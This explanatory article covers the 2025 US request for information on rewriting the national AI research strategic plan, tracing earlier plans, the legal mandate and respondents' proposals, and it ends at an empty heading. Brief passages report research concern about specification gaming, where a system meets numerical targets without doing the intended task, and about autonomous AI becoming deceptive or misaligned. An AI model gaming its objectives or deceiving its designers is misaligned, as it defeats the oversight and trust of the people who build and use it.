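# The 2025 Request for Information on the US National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan

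## Federal AI research plans from 2016 to early 2025

On 29 April 2025 the United States government published a request for information (RFI) in the Federal Register (2025), its official daily journal, asking the public how to rewrite its national plan for federally funded research in artificial intelligence (AI). An RFI invites comment and binds neither the government nor those who answer. Comments were due by 29 May. NITRD (2025), the federal computing-research program whose office ran the request, said the aim was to rewrite the Biden administration's May 2023 plan so that the country could secure its place as "the unrivaled world leader" in AI.

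### What a research plan does

Many federal agencies fund AI research, each with its own mission and budget, and a national plan gives them shared priorities. The first was the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), from the National Science and Technology Council, through which the executive branch coordinates science policy across agencies. The plan set objectives for research within government and for government-funded research elsewhere, such as in universities. It left each agency to choose its own projects, in keeping with its "missions, capabilities, authorities, and budgets".

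Congress appropriates the money for federal AI research, and a strategic plan can affect it only indirectly, through what agencies request and how they divide what they receive. The plan also places no duties on companies. The council declined to set policy on the use of AI in 2016, and it left regulation out of both later versions too.

The council argued for a plan on standard economic grounds. It expected companies to keep investing in AI but to spend too little on work whose benefits they could not keep to themselves. Its examples were public health, criminal justice, environmental sustainability, and long-term research with no near prospect of profit. In 2015 the government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research, and the council thought better coordination would get more out of the money. It is hard to judge from the plans themselves how much they steer spending,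 because an objective as broad as "make long-term investments in AI research" fits almost any project an agency might already want to fund.

### The three bodies behind the request

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) has political responsibility for the plan. Congress created the office in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. It also helps the White House budget office review research spending each year, and its director manages the National Science and Technology Council.

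The National Coordination Office of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (the NITRD office) does the staff work. The program grew out of the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 and brings together the agencies that fund computing research. According to NITRD, these agencies report their spending jointly in an annual supplement to the president's budget. The office supplies technical experts, planning and meeting space, and a subcommittee of the council sets its budget, according to NITRD's page on the office. In June 2016, another of the council's subcommittees assigned the office to create the first plan. Some staff have stayed through every change of president. Faisal D'Souza of the NITRD office was technical coordinator of the task force behind the 2016 plan and sat on the writing team for the 2023 one. In February 2025, D'Souza was the contact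 for the Trump administration's first request for comment on AI policy.

The third body, the National Science Foundation (NSF), is an independent agency that funds research, much of it at universities. The first request appeared in the Federal Register as *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Its heading places the NITRD office under NSF, and its summary states that the office is acting on behalf of OSTP. An NSF clearance officer submitted the document "in support of" the office, citing NSF's founding statute as the legal authority. The April notice followed the same route, under an NSF docket number. OSTP wanted the advice, the NITRD office gathered it, and NSF handled the administrative work of publishing the request. There is little sign in this that NSF was setting policy, though it has long been involved in the program. In both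 2016 and 2023, an NSF assistant director co-chaired the subcommittee that oversees the NITRD office.

### From seven strategies to nine

The Obama administration's 2016 plan had seven strategies, and the first Trump administration revised it in 2019. In September 2018 the NITRD office requested comments on the plan and received nearly 50 responses. Many endorsed the existing approach, and none called for removing a strategy. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) therefore reprinted the original text of all seven strategies, with minor edits, and put new material in shaded boxes above it. Many respondents wanted the government to work more closely with industry, where private research was growing fast, and the council added an eighth strategy on public-private partnerships.

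Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, signed the covering letter for the update in June 2019. The letter linked the update to the American AI Initiative, under which agencies were to prioritize AI research in their budgets. President Donald Trump had launched the initiative by executive order that February. Kratsios became director of OSTP in March 2025, a month before the office asked the public to help rewrite the plan's successor.

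That successor began with another request, which OSTP issued in February 2022 and which drew over 60 responses. A majority touched on ethics and social effects or on safety and security. In the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), the council judged the 2019 strategies still broadly valid and added a ninth. In plain words, the nine are:

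1. Pay for long-term basic research in AI, including ways to make systems more reliable and to manage the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like).
2. Learn how people and AI systems can work well together, and how to measure whether they do.
3. Study the ethical, legal and social effects of AI, with research on fairness, privacy, bias and the ability to explain what a system does.
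4. Make AI systems safe and secure, through better testing and through protection against cyberattacks and weaknesses in data.
5. Build good datasets, computing resources and test environments that researchers can share.
6. Develop technical standards and benchmarks for measuring AI systems.
7. Find out what research workforce the country needs, and train it.
8. Work with universities, companies and other partners to speed up research and turn it into practical uses.
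9. Collaborate with other countries on AI research, on shared problems such as health care and the environment, and on international guidelines and standards.

The ninth strategy was the only new heading, but the council also changed the wording of the older ones. It replaced "long-term investments in AI research" with investments in "fundamental and responsible AI research". The 2019 summary of the third strategy described building ethical and legal concerns into systems by technical means, and the 2023 summary added that AI should "promote equity". The sixth strategy had been simply to develop ways to evaluate AI. In 2023 the council linked it to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a Biden White House statement of principles, and to a voluntary risk-management framework from the government's standards agency. At the start of the executive summary, the council wrote that to seize AI's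 opportunities the country "must first work to manage its risks".

The first Trump administration's 2019 update already contained, in nearly the same words, eight of the nine headings in the plan that the Trump administration was now proposing to replace, including the one on ethics. The Biden administration's distinctive contributions were the framing, the emphasis on equity and risk, and the ninth strategy. Even that strategy had some precedent, since the 2019 update had recognized the importance of cooperation with allies.

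### The duty to update the plan

Successive administrations wrote the plan voluntarily until the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 made it a legal requirement. Congress passed the Act as part of a defense authorization law, and it took effect in January 2021. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the Act made OSTP the coordinator of a national AI initiative and directed NSF to fund AI research and education.

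Section 9413 of title 15 of the U.S. Code required an interagency committee, which the OSTP director sets up through the National Science and Technology Council, to develop a strategic plan within two years of 1 January 2021 and update it at least every three years. The 2023 plan came out in May, more than four months after the first deadline. Counting from its publication, the next update was due by May 2026. The section includes no penalty for lateness.

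Congress also laid down what the plan must cover. The committee has to set goals, priorities and metrics for how agencies will, among other things:

- decide which areas of AI research need federal leadership and investment;
- support long-term funding for research that crosses disciplines;
- support research on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues";
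- provide datasets and computing facilities for research;
- coordinate federal education and workforce training in AI.

A new administration can change the emphasis among these subjects and drop its predecessor's vocabulary, but it cannot lawfully leave a subject out unless Congress amends the Act. Under the same section, the committee must take into account the views of academic, state, industry and other groups. The section does not require a public request for comment, but issuing one is an obvious way to meet that duty, and the government had already done so for every version of the plan.

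### Executive Order 14179

Federal AI policy changed direction in the first week of Trump's second term. On 20 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked a list of Biden's orders, including Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, Biden's main directive on safe and trustworthy AI. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

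The second order refers to Biden's Order 14110 as already revoked. Its opening section states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but its operative sections name no policy that it revokes. They directed senior White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, as far as the law allowed. They also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

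The new policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order also calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump gave three advisers (for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security) 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to submit an action plan for carrying out the policy.

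None of this revoked the 2023 research plan. The council had published it five months before Biden signed Order 14110, so the review did not cover it as an action taken under that order. The plan also met a statutory requirement, which an executive order cannot repeal. To change the research priorities, the administration had to produce a new version.

### The February notice and its 10,068 comments

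The administration first sought comment on the AI Action Plan, the broader policy plan that Order 14179 required. The NITRD office issued the request on 6 February 2025, with responses limited to 15 pages and due by 15 March. Research and development was one of about twenty topics the office suggested, along with chips, data centers, energy, copyright, government purchasing and export controls. The office also wrote that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate" with burdensome requirements.

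NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), the page on which the office published the responses, gives the official count as 10,068, excluding duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. The White House rounded this number in *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025). The law firm Mintz reported a lower total in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 21 March, a month before the government released the comments.

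Neither the government nor the law firm explains the gap of 1,313. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure was an early count. The privacy professionals' association IAPP noted in *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* that the Federal Register's website showed more than 8,700 submissions as of 18 March, none of them yet visible because officials still had to review them. Removing duplicates cannot explain the difference, since it would have made the later number smaller.

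Either figure is far larger than the response to earlier requests, but the comparison overstates interest in the research plan. The requests of 2018 and 2022 concerned a specialized document about federal research, while this one was open to nearly any opinion about AI. The submissions that companies and advocacy groups published themselves show that much of the interest was in copyright and regulation. IAPP found that OpenAI and Google argued they should be free to train models on copyrighted works, which Hollywood and a newspaper chain opposed, and that industry groups pressed Congress for one federal law in place of many state ones. Some submissions did address research, and Mintz cites a state government that wanted federally backed partnerships among universities, national laboratories and companies, as well as larger grant programs and tax incentives to bring researchers and startups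 together with industry.

The NITRD office posted the full set of comments on 24 April 2025 and opened the request on the research plan five days later. It said it would also consider the earlier comments when updating the plan, so organizations that had already given their views on research in March had less reason to write again.

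## What the April 2025 notice asked and how it differs from the 2023 plan

In the April notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the NITRD office asked how "the previous administration's" research plan "can be rewritten" to secure American leadership in AI. The office wanted federal research to speed up innovation, strengthen the economy and national security, promote human flourishing, and maintain US dominance in the field. It asked what the government should prioritize over the next three to five years, though the research itself could take much longer to produce results. The three-to-five-year period fits the law fairly well, since Congress requires a new version of the plan at least every three years.

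The office added that the new plan would follow the AI Action Plan, which White House advisers were still preparing. Comments on the research plan closed on 29 May, almost two months before the action plan was due. Respondents therefore had to propose research priorities before seeing the policy those priorities would have to fit.

### The case for public funding

The office argued that the government should pay for AI research where private investment is too small or where the national interest requires the government to lead. Companies, it said, concentrate on applications that promise quick returns and have less reason to pay for work that takes years and may never make money. Its examples of such work were national security, the resilience of public infrastructure, and scientific discovery. It also credited two techniques to government-funded research: neural networks, the layered mathematical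 models behind most current AI, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

The Obama administration made largely the same argument in 2016. The National Science and Technology Council repeated it in 2023, when it wrote that research funding should help with "the challenges that other sectors will not address on their own". The administrations differ over which neglected work matters most. In 2016 the council's examples included public health and criminal justice, and in 2023 it stressed public rights and safety. The economic argument doesn't settle that choice, because research on the social effects of AI may be as unprofitable for a company as research on protecting the water supply, and so would pass the office's test equally well.

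Some of the office's suggestions meet the test less easily. Its list of possible priorities includes AI agents and robots, and companies were already spending heavily on both in early 2025. The case for them has to rest mainly on national interest, and the office restricted that entry to work "with strategic competitiveness implications".

### The twelve research areas

The office put twelve examples of possible priorities into a single long sentence, without ranking them. They fall into five rough groups:

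- Basic research on AI: algorithms, mathematical foundations and computing methods that may have no immediate commercial use; new hardware and designs "beyond deep learning", the training of many-layered neural networks; and systems that can reason, adapt and keep working when conditions change.
- Research tied to competition with other countries: high-risk, high-reward projects in important fields, including human-AI interaction; and agentic and physically embodied AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision and systems that act through a body, such as robots.
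- Security and government: AI for national security and critical infrastructure; cybersecurity and cyberspace operations beyond commercial uses; and AI for the public sector.
- Support for the field: research into standards, security and reliability; and infrastructure for people who do AI research.
- Science and work: AI that speeds up scientific discovery where private investment falls short; and AI systems and education that support American workers and raise productivity.

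The wording is broad and sometimes ambiguous. The phrase "next-generation AI hardware and architectures beyond deep learning" could mean any new hardware, or only hardware for methods other than deep learning. "Infrastructure support" could mean computing power, data, software or all of these. The US military uses "cyberspace operations" for both attack and defense, so agencies could fund a wide range of projects under that term.

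Outside the list, the office asked for new ways to set up research partnerships with industry and universities. Kratsios, the OSTP director, had raised the same subject earlier that month. According to FedScoop's *White House seeks input to revise national AI research and development plan*, he called for more inventive ways to spend public research money, including prizes, fast and flexible grants, and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product if someone develops it. So the new plan might have changed how the government pays for research as well as which research it pays for.

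### The rules for comments

The public had 30 days to respond, through the government's website for comments or by email. Each person or institution could send one response. The office allowed up to ten pages, in 12-point type or larger, but preferred two, which leaves little room to defend the priorities a response names.

Respondents had to identify themselves and include a set statement that let the government reuse their text in the new plan "without attribution". They could not edit or remove a comment once they submitted it on the website. The office warned them to leave out business secrets, copyrighted material and sensitive personal details, because it might post the responses online or have to release them under freedom of information law. Respondents also paid their own costs.

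The attribution rule makes it harder to judge how the comments influenced the plan. If officials adopted a respondent's idea, or even the exact wording, they would not have to name the source. A reader could compare the new plan with the published responses, but a match would prove little if several organizations had made the same suggestion.

The office also promised to consider the roughly 10,000 comments on the AI Action Plan. It did not explain how officials would pick out the material on research, or how much weight they would give it relative to comments written for the strategic plan.

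### Comparison with the nine strategies

Seven of the nine strategies in the 2023 plan have at least a partial match in the April notice. The notice has no match for the strategy on ethical, legal and social effects or the one on international collaboration.

| Strategy in the 2023 plan | Nearest match in the April notice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fundamental and responsible research | Algorithms, mathematics, hardware, reasoning | No mention of responsible research |
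| 2. Human-AI collaboration | Human-AI interaction | One example within a broader entry |
| 3. Ethical, legal and social effects | None | Absent |
| 4. Safety and security | Security, reliability and robustness | No mention of safety |
| 5. Shared data, computing and test environments | Infrastructure support for researchers | No mention of data or testing |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Research into standards | No mention of benchmarks |
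| 7. Research workforce | Education and AI systems for workers | More about workers in general than researchers |
| 8. Public-private partnerships | New forms of partnership with industry and universities | No mention of civil society groups |
| 9. International collaboration | None | Absent |

Basic research is the clearest continuity between the two documents. It comes first in both, and both justify it on the grounds that companies will underinvest in it. Standards also carried over. *Accelerate AI-Driven Innovation* (2025), published the day after the notice by the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary technical standards in the United States, reported that the government had identified standards as a potential priority.

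Some subjects appear in both documents but serve different purposes. In 2023 the council gave human-AI collaboration its own strategy, which included research on how people and machines can work as teams and when people should trust a system's output. The April notice lists human-AI interaction as one example of research that could help the country compete. The 2023 workforce strategy covered both the supply of AI researchers and the retraining of other workers. In it, the council noted that half of the AI experts in American universities and companies were born abroad, and suggested supporting visiting students and scholars with pathways to citizenship. The April entry refers only to "American workers" and productivity.

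Several of the subjects that look new in 2025 were already in the 2023 plan, but less prominently. The plan's first strategy had a section on robots that covered "autonomous laboratories", where AI-controlled machines design and test new drugs and materials. Another section covered hardware, including processors modeled on the organization of the brain. The council also cited federally funded AI work on fusion energy and on the virus that causes COVID-19 as examples of scientific discovery. It wanted research on combining deep learning with methods that generate programs, a precedent for the 2025 interest in alternatives to deep learning. In 2025 the office moved these topics from sections inside a strategy to a short list of leading examples.

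Agentic AI and cyberspace operations are more plausibly new topics. The 2023 plan has no section on AI agents. Its section on securing AI covers attacks on AI systems, such as "data poisoning" (tampering with training data), while the April entry on cyberspace is about using AI as a tool in cyberspace conflicts. The office also gave national security and government applications their own entries, whereas in 2023 the council mentioned both but made neither a strategy.

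### What is missing from the notice

The text of the April notice does not contain the words "ethical", "legal", "societal", "bias", "fairness", "privacy" or "equity". The closest it comes is a mention of "human flourishing" and a statement that AI development should serve "broad public interests". The 2023 plan proposed a substantial program on ethical, legal and societal issues, including ways to measure fairness and privacy, studies of AI's effects on jobs and workplaces, and research on countering deepfakes. It also raised the possibility of review boards that would steer researchers away from projects with a risk of harm and no clear benefit.

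The office also did not mention international collaboration, allies or foreign partners. It referred to other countries only by implication, as competitors in a field that the United States means to dominate. In the 2023 plan, the council described joint research with Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but it also told agencies to weigh the risks of working with countries that might not share democratic values, and it wanted allies to help keep advanced AI away from adversaries.

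The notice also omits the word "data", which is odd in a document about AI research, and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program to give researchers computing power, data and training. In 2023 the council planned to use seven main measures of agencies' progress. Three concerned NAIRR: how much agencies invested in it, who used it, and how many datasets it offered. These omissions are probably the least significant, because "infrastructure support" for researchers could easily cover both NAIRR and shared datasets.

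The absence of "safety" is harder to assess, because the office did include security, reliability and robustness. "Risk" appears only in the phrase "high-risk, high-reward", where it means the risk that a project will fail. In the 2023 plan, safety means preventing a system from producing new harm, and security means monitoring the system's integrity. An AI system could therefore be secure and reliable but still cause harm because its designers gave it a badly chosen goal. The council had called for research on one version of this problem, "specification gaming", in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the intended task. It had also listed "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among long-term risks that needed more study. A researcher could present some of this work as research on reliability, but the office did not explicitly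 invite it.

### How much the omissions prove

These gaps are weak evidence that the administration meant to drop a subject. The office wrote that the priorities "may include, but are not limited to" its examples, and it ended the list by saying that many other areas could be relevant. The list is also a single sentence with twelve examples, too short to cover most of what the council included in its 2023 plan of nearly forty pages.

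By law, the plan must still cover some of the subjects that the notice left out. The office did not cite the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, but the U.S. Code still requires the plan to address ethics, safety, bias and datasets. The plan must also contain metrics for evaluating agencies, though the office did not ask for suggestions on those. Of the missing subjects, a new administration could most easily drop international collaboration, because Congress did not require the plan to cover it and only asked a separate advisory committee to give advice on opportunities for it.

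Spending decisions would be better evidence than the wording of a request. FedScoop reported that, around the time of the notice, NSF was terminating grants that did not fit its priorities. An independent tracker, built from submissions and public data, listed hundreds of canceled awards, including some for AI research. The report does not break these awards down by subject, so it is unclear from the report whether NSF was cutting work on ethics or safety in particular. Still, the cancellations show that an agency could change its research portfolio before any new plan existed.

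### The February 2022 request

The 2022 request that preceded the 2023 plan is a better comparison for the April 2025 notice than the plan itself, because the request and the notice are both short invitations to comment. Both gave the public about 30 days to respond and limited responses to ten pages.

The Biden administration did more to seek out people who might not otherwise have replied. NITRD's *Listening Sessions on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2022) announced two four-hour online meetings where participants could speak for three minutes each. The organizers wanted to reach groups "too often left out of the conversation". The April notice accepted only written comments.

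The questions also differed in tone. NITRD's *Request for Information to the Update of the National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022) asked how the plan "should be revised and improved". It invited people to add to, remove or modify the existing strategic aims, and it quoted the list of subjects Congress had required, including ethics, safety and bias. In April 2025 the office asked for a rewrite of the nine strategies without listing them.

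American leadership was a goal in both 2022 and 2025. In 2022 OSTP wanted the country to lead in technologies critical to its prosperity and national security, alongside values such as openness, equity and democracy. It suggested research on climate change, health care and jobs, especially for underserved communities, and on harm from the unequal treatment of demographic groups. It also invited comments on privacy, civil liberties and international cooperation. Parker and Richardson (2022) presented the request for the White House in *OSTP's Continuing Work on AI Technology and Uses that Can Benefit Us*. They praised AI's promise in medicine and elsewhere, but warned that it "too often compounds historical patterns of bias and deepens existing inequality". OSTP expressed no comparable concern in April 2025.

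This framing probably affected the answers. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *Response to Request for Information to the Update of the National Artificial* (2022), by researchers from Princeton, Microsoft Research and Cornell, discussed equity, as the request had invited respondents to do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Update of the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2022), the business lobby's response, began with American technological leadership. The council later reported that most responses had touched on ethics or safety, and took this as a sign of growing public concern. Some of that majority must have come from the wording of the request, and the April notice could have had the opposite effect on its respondents.

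The themes of the 2022 request were a better guide to the 2023 plan than its omissions. Two of those themes became more prominent in the plan, where the council wrote equity into the strategy on ethics and gave international collaboration a strategy of its own. The request did not list hardware or robots among its suggested topics, but the council devoted sections of the plan to both. One case cannot establish a rule, but it supports giving much more weight to the April notice's emphasis on competition, security and basic research than to what the office left out.

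## What respondents asked for in May 2025

The NITRD office published the responses to the April notice on 11 June 2025, less than two weeks after comments closed. It counted 333 after removing duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. Another version of the page, NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), gives 332, and the office does not explain the difference. Either number is about five times the number of responses to the 2022 request and a small fraction of the number on the Action Plan.

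Many organizations also posted their submissions on their own websites. These come mainly from think tanks, trade associations and nonprofits that regularly comment on federal policy, with few from individuals, so they are not a statistical sample of the 333 submissions. When several of them ask for the same thing, that is evidence that quite different groups supported it, but it doesn't show what share of all respondents did.

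### Answers from AI companies

Google, IBM, Anthropic and Amazon all answered the April notice and asked for sustained federal funding for research, according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships in the National AI* (2025). Google's priorities included algorithms, chip design, and a program to teach scientists and science students to use AI. Amazon wanted continued support for fields in which it works with universities, such as robotics, quantum computing and semiconductors.

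Anthropic mainly asked for work on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer how an AI model produces its outputs. Under the notice's reasoning, the government should fund research that companies neglect, but this does not apply straightforwardly because Anthropic does interpretability research itself. The company argued instead that government and universities should help develop the field so that it would not be confined to private firms.

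Washington Technology presented the four companies as examples, so OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, which it did not mention, may also have responded. Companies could also comment through trade associations. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, told the government that its members included many leading AI developers.

Companies' comments on the Action Plan are easy to mistake for answers to the April notice, because the same office ran both requests and Faisal D'Souza was the contact for both. Anthropic (2025), for instance, wrote to D'Souza about the Action Plan on 6 March, more than seven weeks before the April notice appeared. OpenAI and Google also made their copyright arguments that month in response to the earlier request. Some respondents mixed the two up themselves. The National Education Association (2025), a teachers' union, wrote its May letter about the research plan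 but referred to the Action Plan in the reuse statement that the notice required.

### The breadth of safety research

The April notice did not mention safety, but many of these organizations asked for some form of safety research. They disagreed about how much that research should cover.

The broadest proposal came from Partnership on AI (2025), a nonprofit whose nearly 130 partners include companies, universities, media organizations and civil society groups. The nonprofit wanted to keep all nine strategies in the 2023 plan, arguing that they reflected bipartisan agreement and balanced opportunities and risks well. It asked NSF to fund more social science on AI, including dedicated grants for ethical, legal and societal questions. Its suggested additions included research on the reliability of AI agents, which existing tests for language models measure poorly, and on how AI affects job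 quality as well as the number of jobs and their pay.

In *Response to Request for Information*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins and Inglesby (2025) also supported the nine strategies, but they wanted to refocus the safety and security strategy on high-consequence threats, especially biological ones. They argued that to keep up with foreign competitors, the United States should limit safety and security restrictions to threats to national security, as they said China does in its research program.

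That argument applies more strongly to restrictions than to research. A rule about dangerous experiments can slow a laboratory down, but a grant to study biased hiring software only uses money that could go to biosecurity. Hopkins and Inglesby also wanted the US AI Safety Institute, part of the government's standards agency, to continue its work on testing and reliability. They seem to have wanted a change of priorities more than an end to general safety research.

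The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concentrated on advanced systems and foreign adversaries. In its *Response to OSTP RFI*, it proposed four research goals:

- Strengthen the security and reliability of AI models, and the methods for assessing what they can do.
- Make AI supply chains and infrastructure more secure.
- Develop ways to monitor the AI capabilities of adversaries.
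- Evaluate, secure and support systems in which several AI agents interact.

IAPS warned that AI systems with more autonomy might become deceptive or "misaligned", meaning that they pursue goals their designers did not intend. For promising research, it pointed to a survey that its staff had conducted with outside researchers. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts from universities, industry and civil society to rate research areas from a list of 105, to find where an extra dollar would reduce risk most. Each expert rated only part of the list, so the result for any one area depends on fewer than 53 opinions. Because the list covered only reliability and security, the survey can't show whether money would do more good there or in other research, such as on jobs or discrimination. Partnership on AI and the Johns Hopkins center disagree mainly on that question.

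The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank, also emphasized advanced systems in *Securing America's AI Future* (2025). It wanted agencies to fund high-risk projects on interpretability and reliability, because the operational risks of using systems they do not understand discourage officials from adopting AI. It also wanted better methods for evaluating highly capable systems, which it thought the government was well placed to develop because it is neutral between companies, can sustain long projects and has access to classified information.

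CNAS also recommended research that anticipates rapid progress in AI. It conceded that such progress was not guaranteed, but argued that this research would have the greatest effect in the situations where AI proves most transformative. Rapid progress need not be likely for this argument to hold, but its probability and the benefit of preparing early must be large enough to justify taking money from research that would be useful however fast AI advances.

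Omaar (2025), of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data and AI, objected to the 2023 plan's emphasis on risk. Omaar found the plan's topics appropriate but thought its overall approach was to prevent harm and assume that benefits would follow. Omaar argued that making AI safer does not guarantee that people will find it usable or adopt it where it is most needed. Partnership on AI argued almost the opposite, that dealing with risks builds the trust that leads people to adopt AI, which makes the country more competitive. Both could be right, since safety may be necessary for adoption but not sufficient.

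### Computing access and basic research

The most common request was to support or expand NAIRR, the federal computing program for researchers. At least eight of the organizations made it, including business groups and safety-minded think tanks. The most ambitious version came from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan* proposed turning NAIRR into a permanent, publicly funded computing service, with some capacity set aside for high-risk and interdisciplinary research.

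Others stressed who would benefit from NAIRR. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation, which represents more than 105 US institutions, asked for equitable access, including for researchers in underrepresented regions (CASC, 2025). TechNet expected NAIRR to help startups, smaller public universities and community colleges. The Business Software Alliance, in a summary by BSA (2025), and Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, also wanted to expand it. Their agreement is not surprising, because the program offers universities computing time and companies new research and a larger supply of trained people.

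However, NAIRR could not let universities match the largest companies. CNAS acknowledged that NAIRR's computing power was only a fraction of what leading companies have. Hopkins and Inglesby cited an estimate that training the largest models would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The realistic benefit of a larger NAIRR is therefore that academics could run more and bigger experiments. TechNet, Business Roundtable and CASC did not estimate the cost of an expansion in their submissions.

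Hopkins and Inglesby considered capital a bottleneck, along with computing, data and technical talent. They suggested that the government invest in startups and keep some of the returns, like In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. They said it could also negotiate royalties when joint research with a company leads to a commercial product.

Several respondents compared American spending with China's. CNAS put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. TechNet's comparison of public spending was much less favorable to the United States. It reported that China's central government had allocated $55 billion to science and technology research in 2025, while growth in US government research spending had slowed since 2019 and been negative in some years. The two sets of figures do not contradict each other, because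 CNAS's cover only private investment in AI and TechNet's cover public spending on all research. Both organizations used their figures to argue that private investment alone would not be enough.

TechNet also blamed "recent cuts to federal science and technology programs" for worsening the gap, an unusually direct criticism in comments that otherwise supported the administration's aims. The Computing Research Association made a related point without mentioning the cuts. According to the Computing Community Consortium, which helped with the response, the association described AI as an amplifier of science that depends on other fields to collect data, ask the important questions and check the answers. Biologists, for example, still have to test whether drugs designed by an AI system work. The association therefore wanted steady funding across science and engineering, including the social, behavioral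 and economic sciences. Cutting those fields to pay for AI research could weaken the AI research as well.

Respondents also widely supported the notice's interest in alternatives to current methods. In comments quoted by Washington Technology, IBM asked for research beyond the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT and most other leading language models. It argued that transformers are hard to explain, use a lot of energy and sometimes invent facts. Hugging Face suggested research on more efficient designs such as Mamba, which processes long sequences differently from transformers. This is narrower than the notice's "beyond deep learning", because Mamba still uses deep learning. CASC and TechNet repeated the notice's broader wording.

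### Open models and secure research

Hugging Face wanted the government to treat open models, which anyone can download and adapt, as public infrastructure like roads or electricity. It emphasized small models that a rural clinic or community college could afford to run, and proposed research on compressing models to run on phones. As evidence, it cited its own OlympicCoder, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which outperformed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 on complex coding tasks. That result is a good argument for small specialized models, but not evidence that they can replace large ones across many tasks.

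Partnership on AI supported research on open models but was more cautious. It noted that companies have little financial reason to give models away, and that once a model is released, nobody can reliably monitor it or switch it off. It asked for public money to build open models and to study their dangers.

The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, also supported open AI but was concerned about its security. It proposed comparing the weaknesses of open and closed systems and building automated tools to check public collections of models and software for tampering. It suggested that competitions like those run by the Pentagon's research agency could produce these tools. It also wanted cryptographic records of who had changed a model and how. For AI agents, it recommended persistent identifiers and detailed logs, so that investigators could trace a harmful action to the agent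 responsible. Such logs could create privacy problems, although R Street separately asked for research on ways to analyze data without exposing it.

MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, instead emphasized the threat from China and Russia, which it warned were trying to steal, corrupt or destroy American AI research. It wanted stronger protection for data centers, research into adversaries' AI capabilities, and constant testing of American systems by teams that imitate attackers. The results would inform export controls and sanctions. Institutions could then control which findings they share and when.

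MITRE's proposals would be hard to reconcile with a policy of releasing as much as possible, but they conflict only partly with Hugging Face's. Hugging Face wanted the government to digitize and release public records and cultural archives, while MITRE was most concerned with sensitive research and government data. MITRE also envisioned separate computing facilities for open, controlled and classified work. Agencies could follow both organizations' advice if they sorted their data and projects carefully, though the two would probably disagree about borderline cases, such as a powerful general-purpose model trained with public money.

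Respondents also differed over foreign researchers. TechNet wanted the government to fund joint research with other countries and offer visas to AI researchers and professionals, and the Business Software Alliance asked for continued international coordination. MITRE called for vetting of researchers, similar to security clearances but not limited to government employees and contractors. The United States could both recruit abroad and vet recruits, but slow checks would make it less attractive to the scientists TechNet hoped to bring in.

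### Standards and outside audits

Companies generally wanted the government to help develop technical standards as long as industry kept a leading role. Google and Amazon said American participation in this work would help the country's technology succeed abroad, according to Washington Technology. Business Roundtable wanted standards to be voluntary, flexible and "industry-driven".

Business groups also defended the AI Safety Institute, even though it dated from the Biden administration. Business Roundtable argued that the institute's tests and guidelines would speed up trustworthy innovation. *BSA Backs NAIRR, Safety Institute in Comments on Research Strategy* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that the Business Software Alliance asked for continued support for the institute. The Johns Hopkins center and Partnership on AI also favored it, so it had supporters on both sides of the disagreement over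 how broad safety research should be. It may have appealed to companies because it gave them a technical partner in government without regulating them.

Respondents agreed less about third-party audits. IBM asked the government to leave them out of AI standards, according to Washington Technology, because they could delay models early in development. It preferred testing trained models under attack and in worst-case conditions. R Street Institute supported voluntary audit standards and common security metrics to make audits consistent. Partnership on AI wanted research on audits, certification and other kinds of testing. It argued that shareholders press large companies to launch products quickly, and that smaller companies often can't afford thorough tests of their own.

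MITRE wanted to rely on existing industry regulators and give them better methods. It proposed a network of laboratories to test AI in different sectors, such as medical devices or self-driving cars. Much of this dispute is about regulation, which a research plan cannot decide. Studying how to audit well is still worthwhile despite IBM's objection to required audits, and a good study might even show when audits are a waste of time.

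### Research on AI in use

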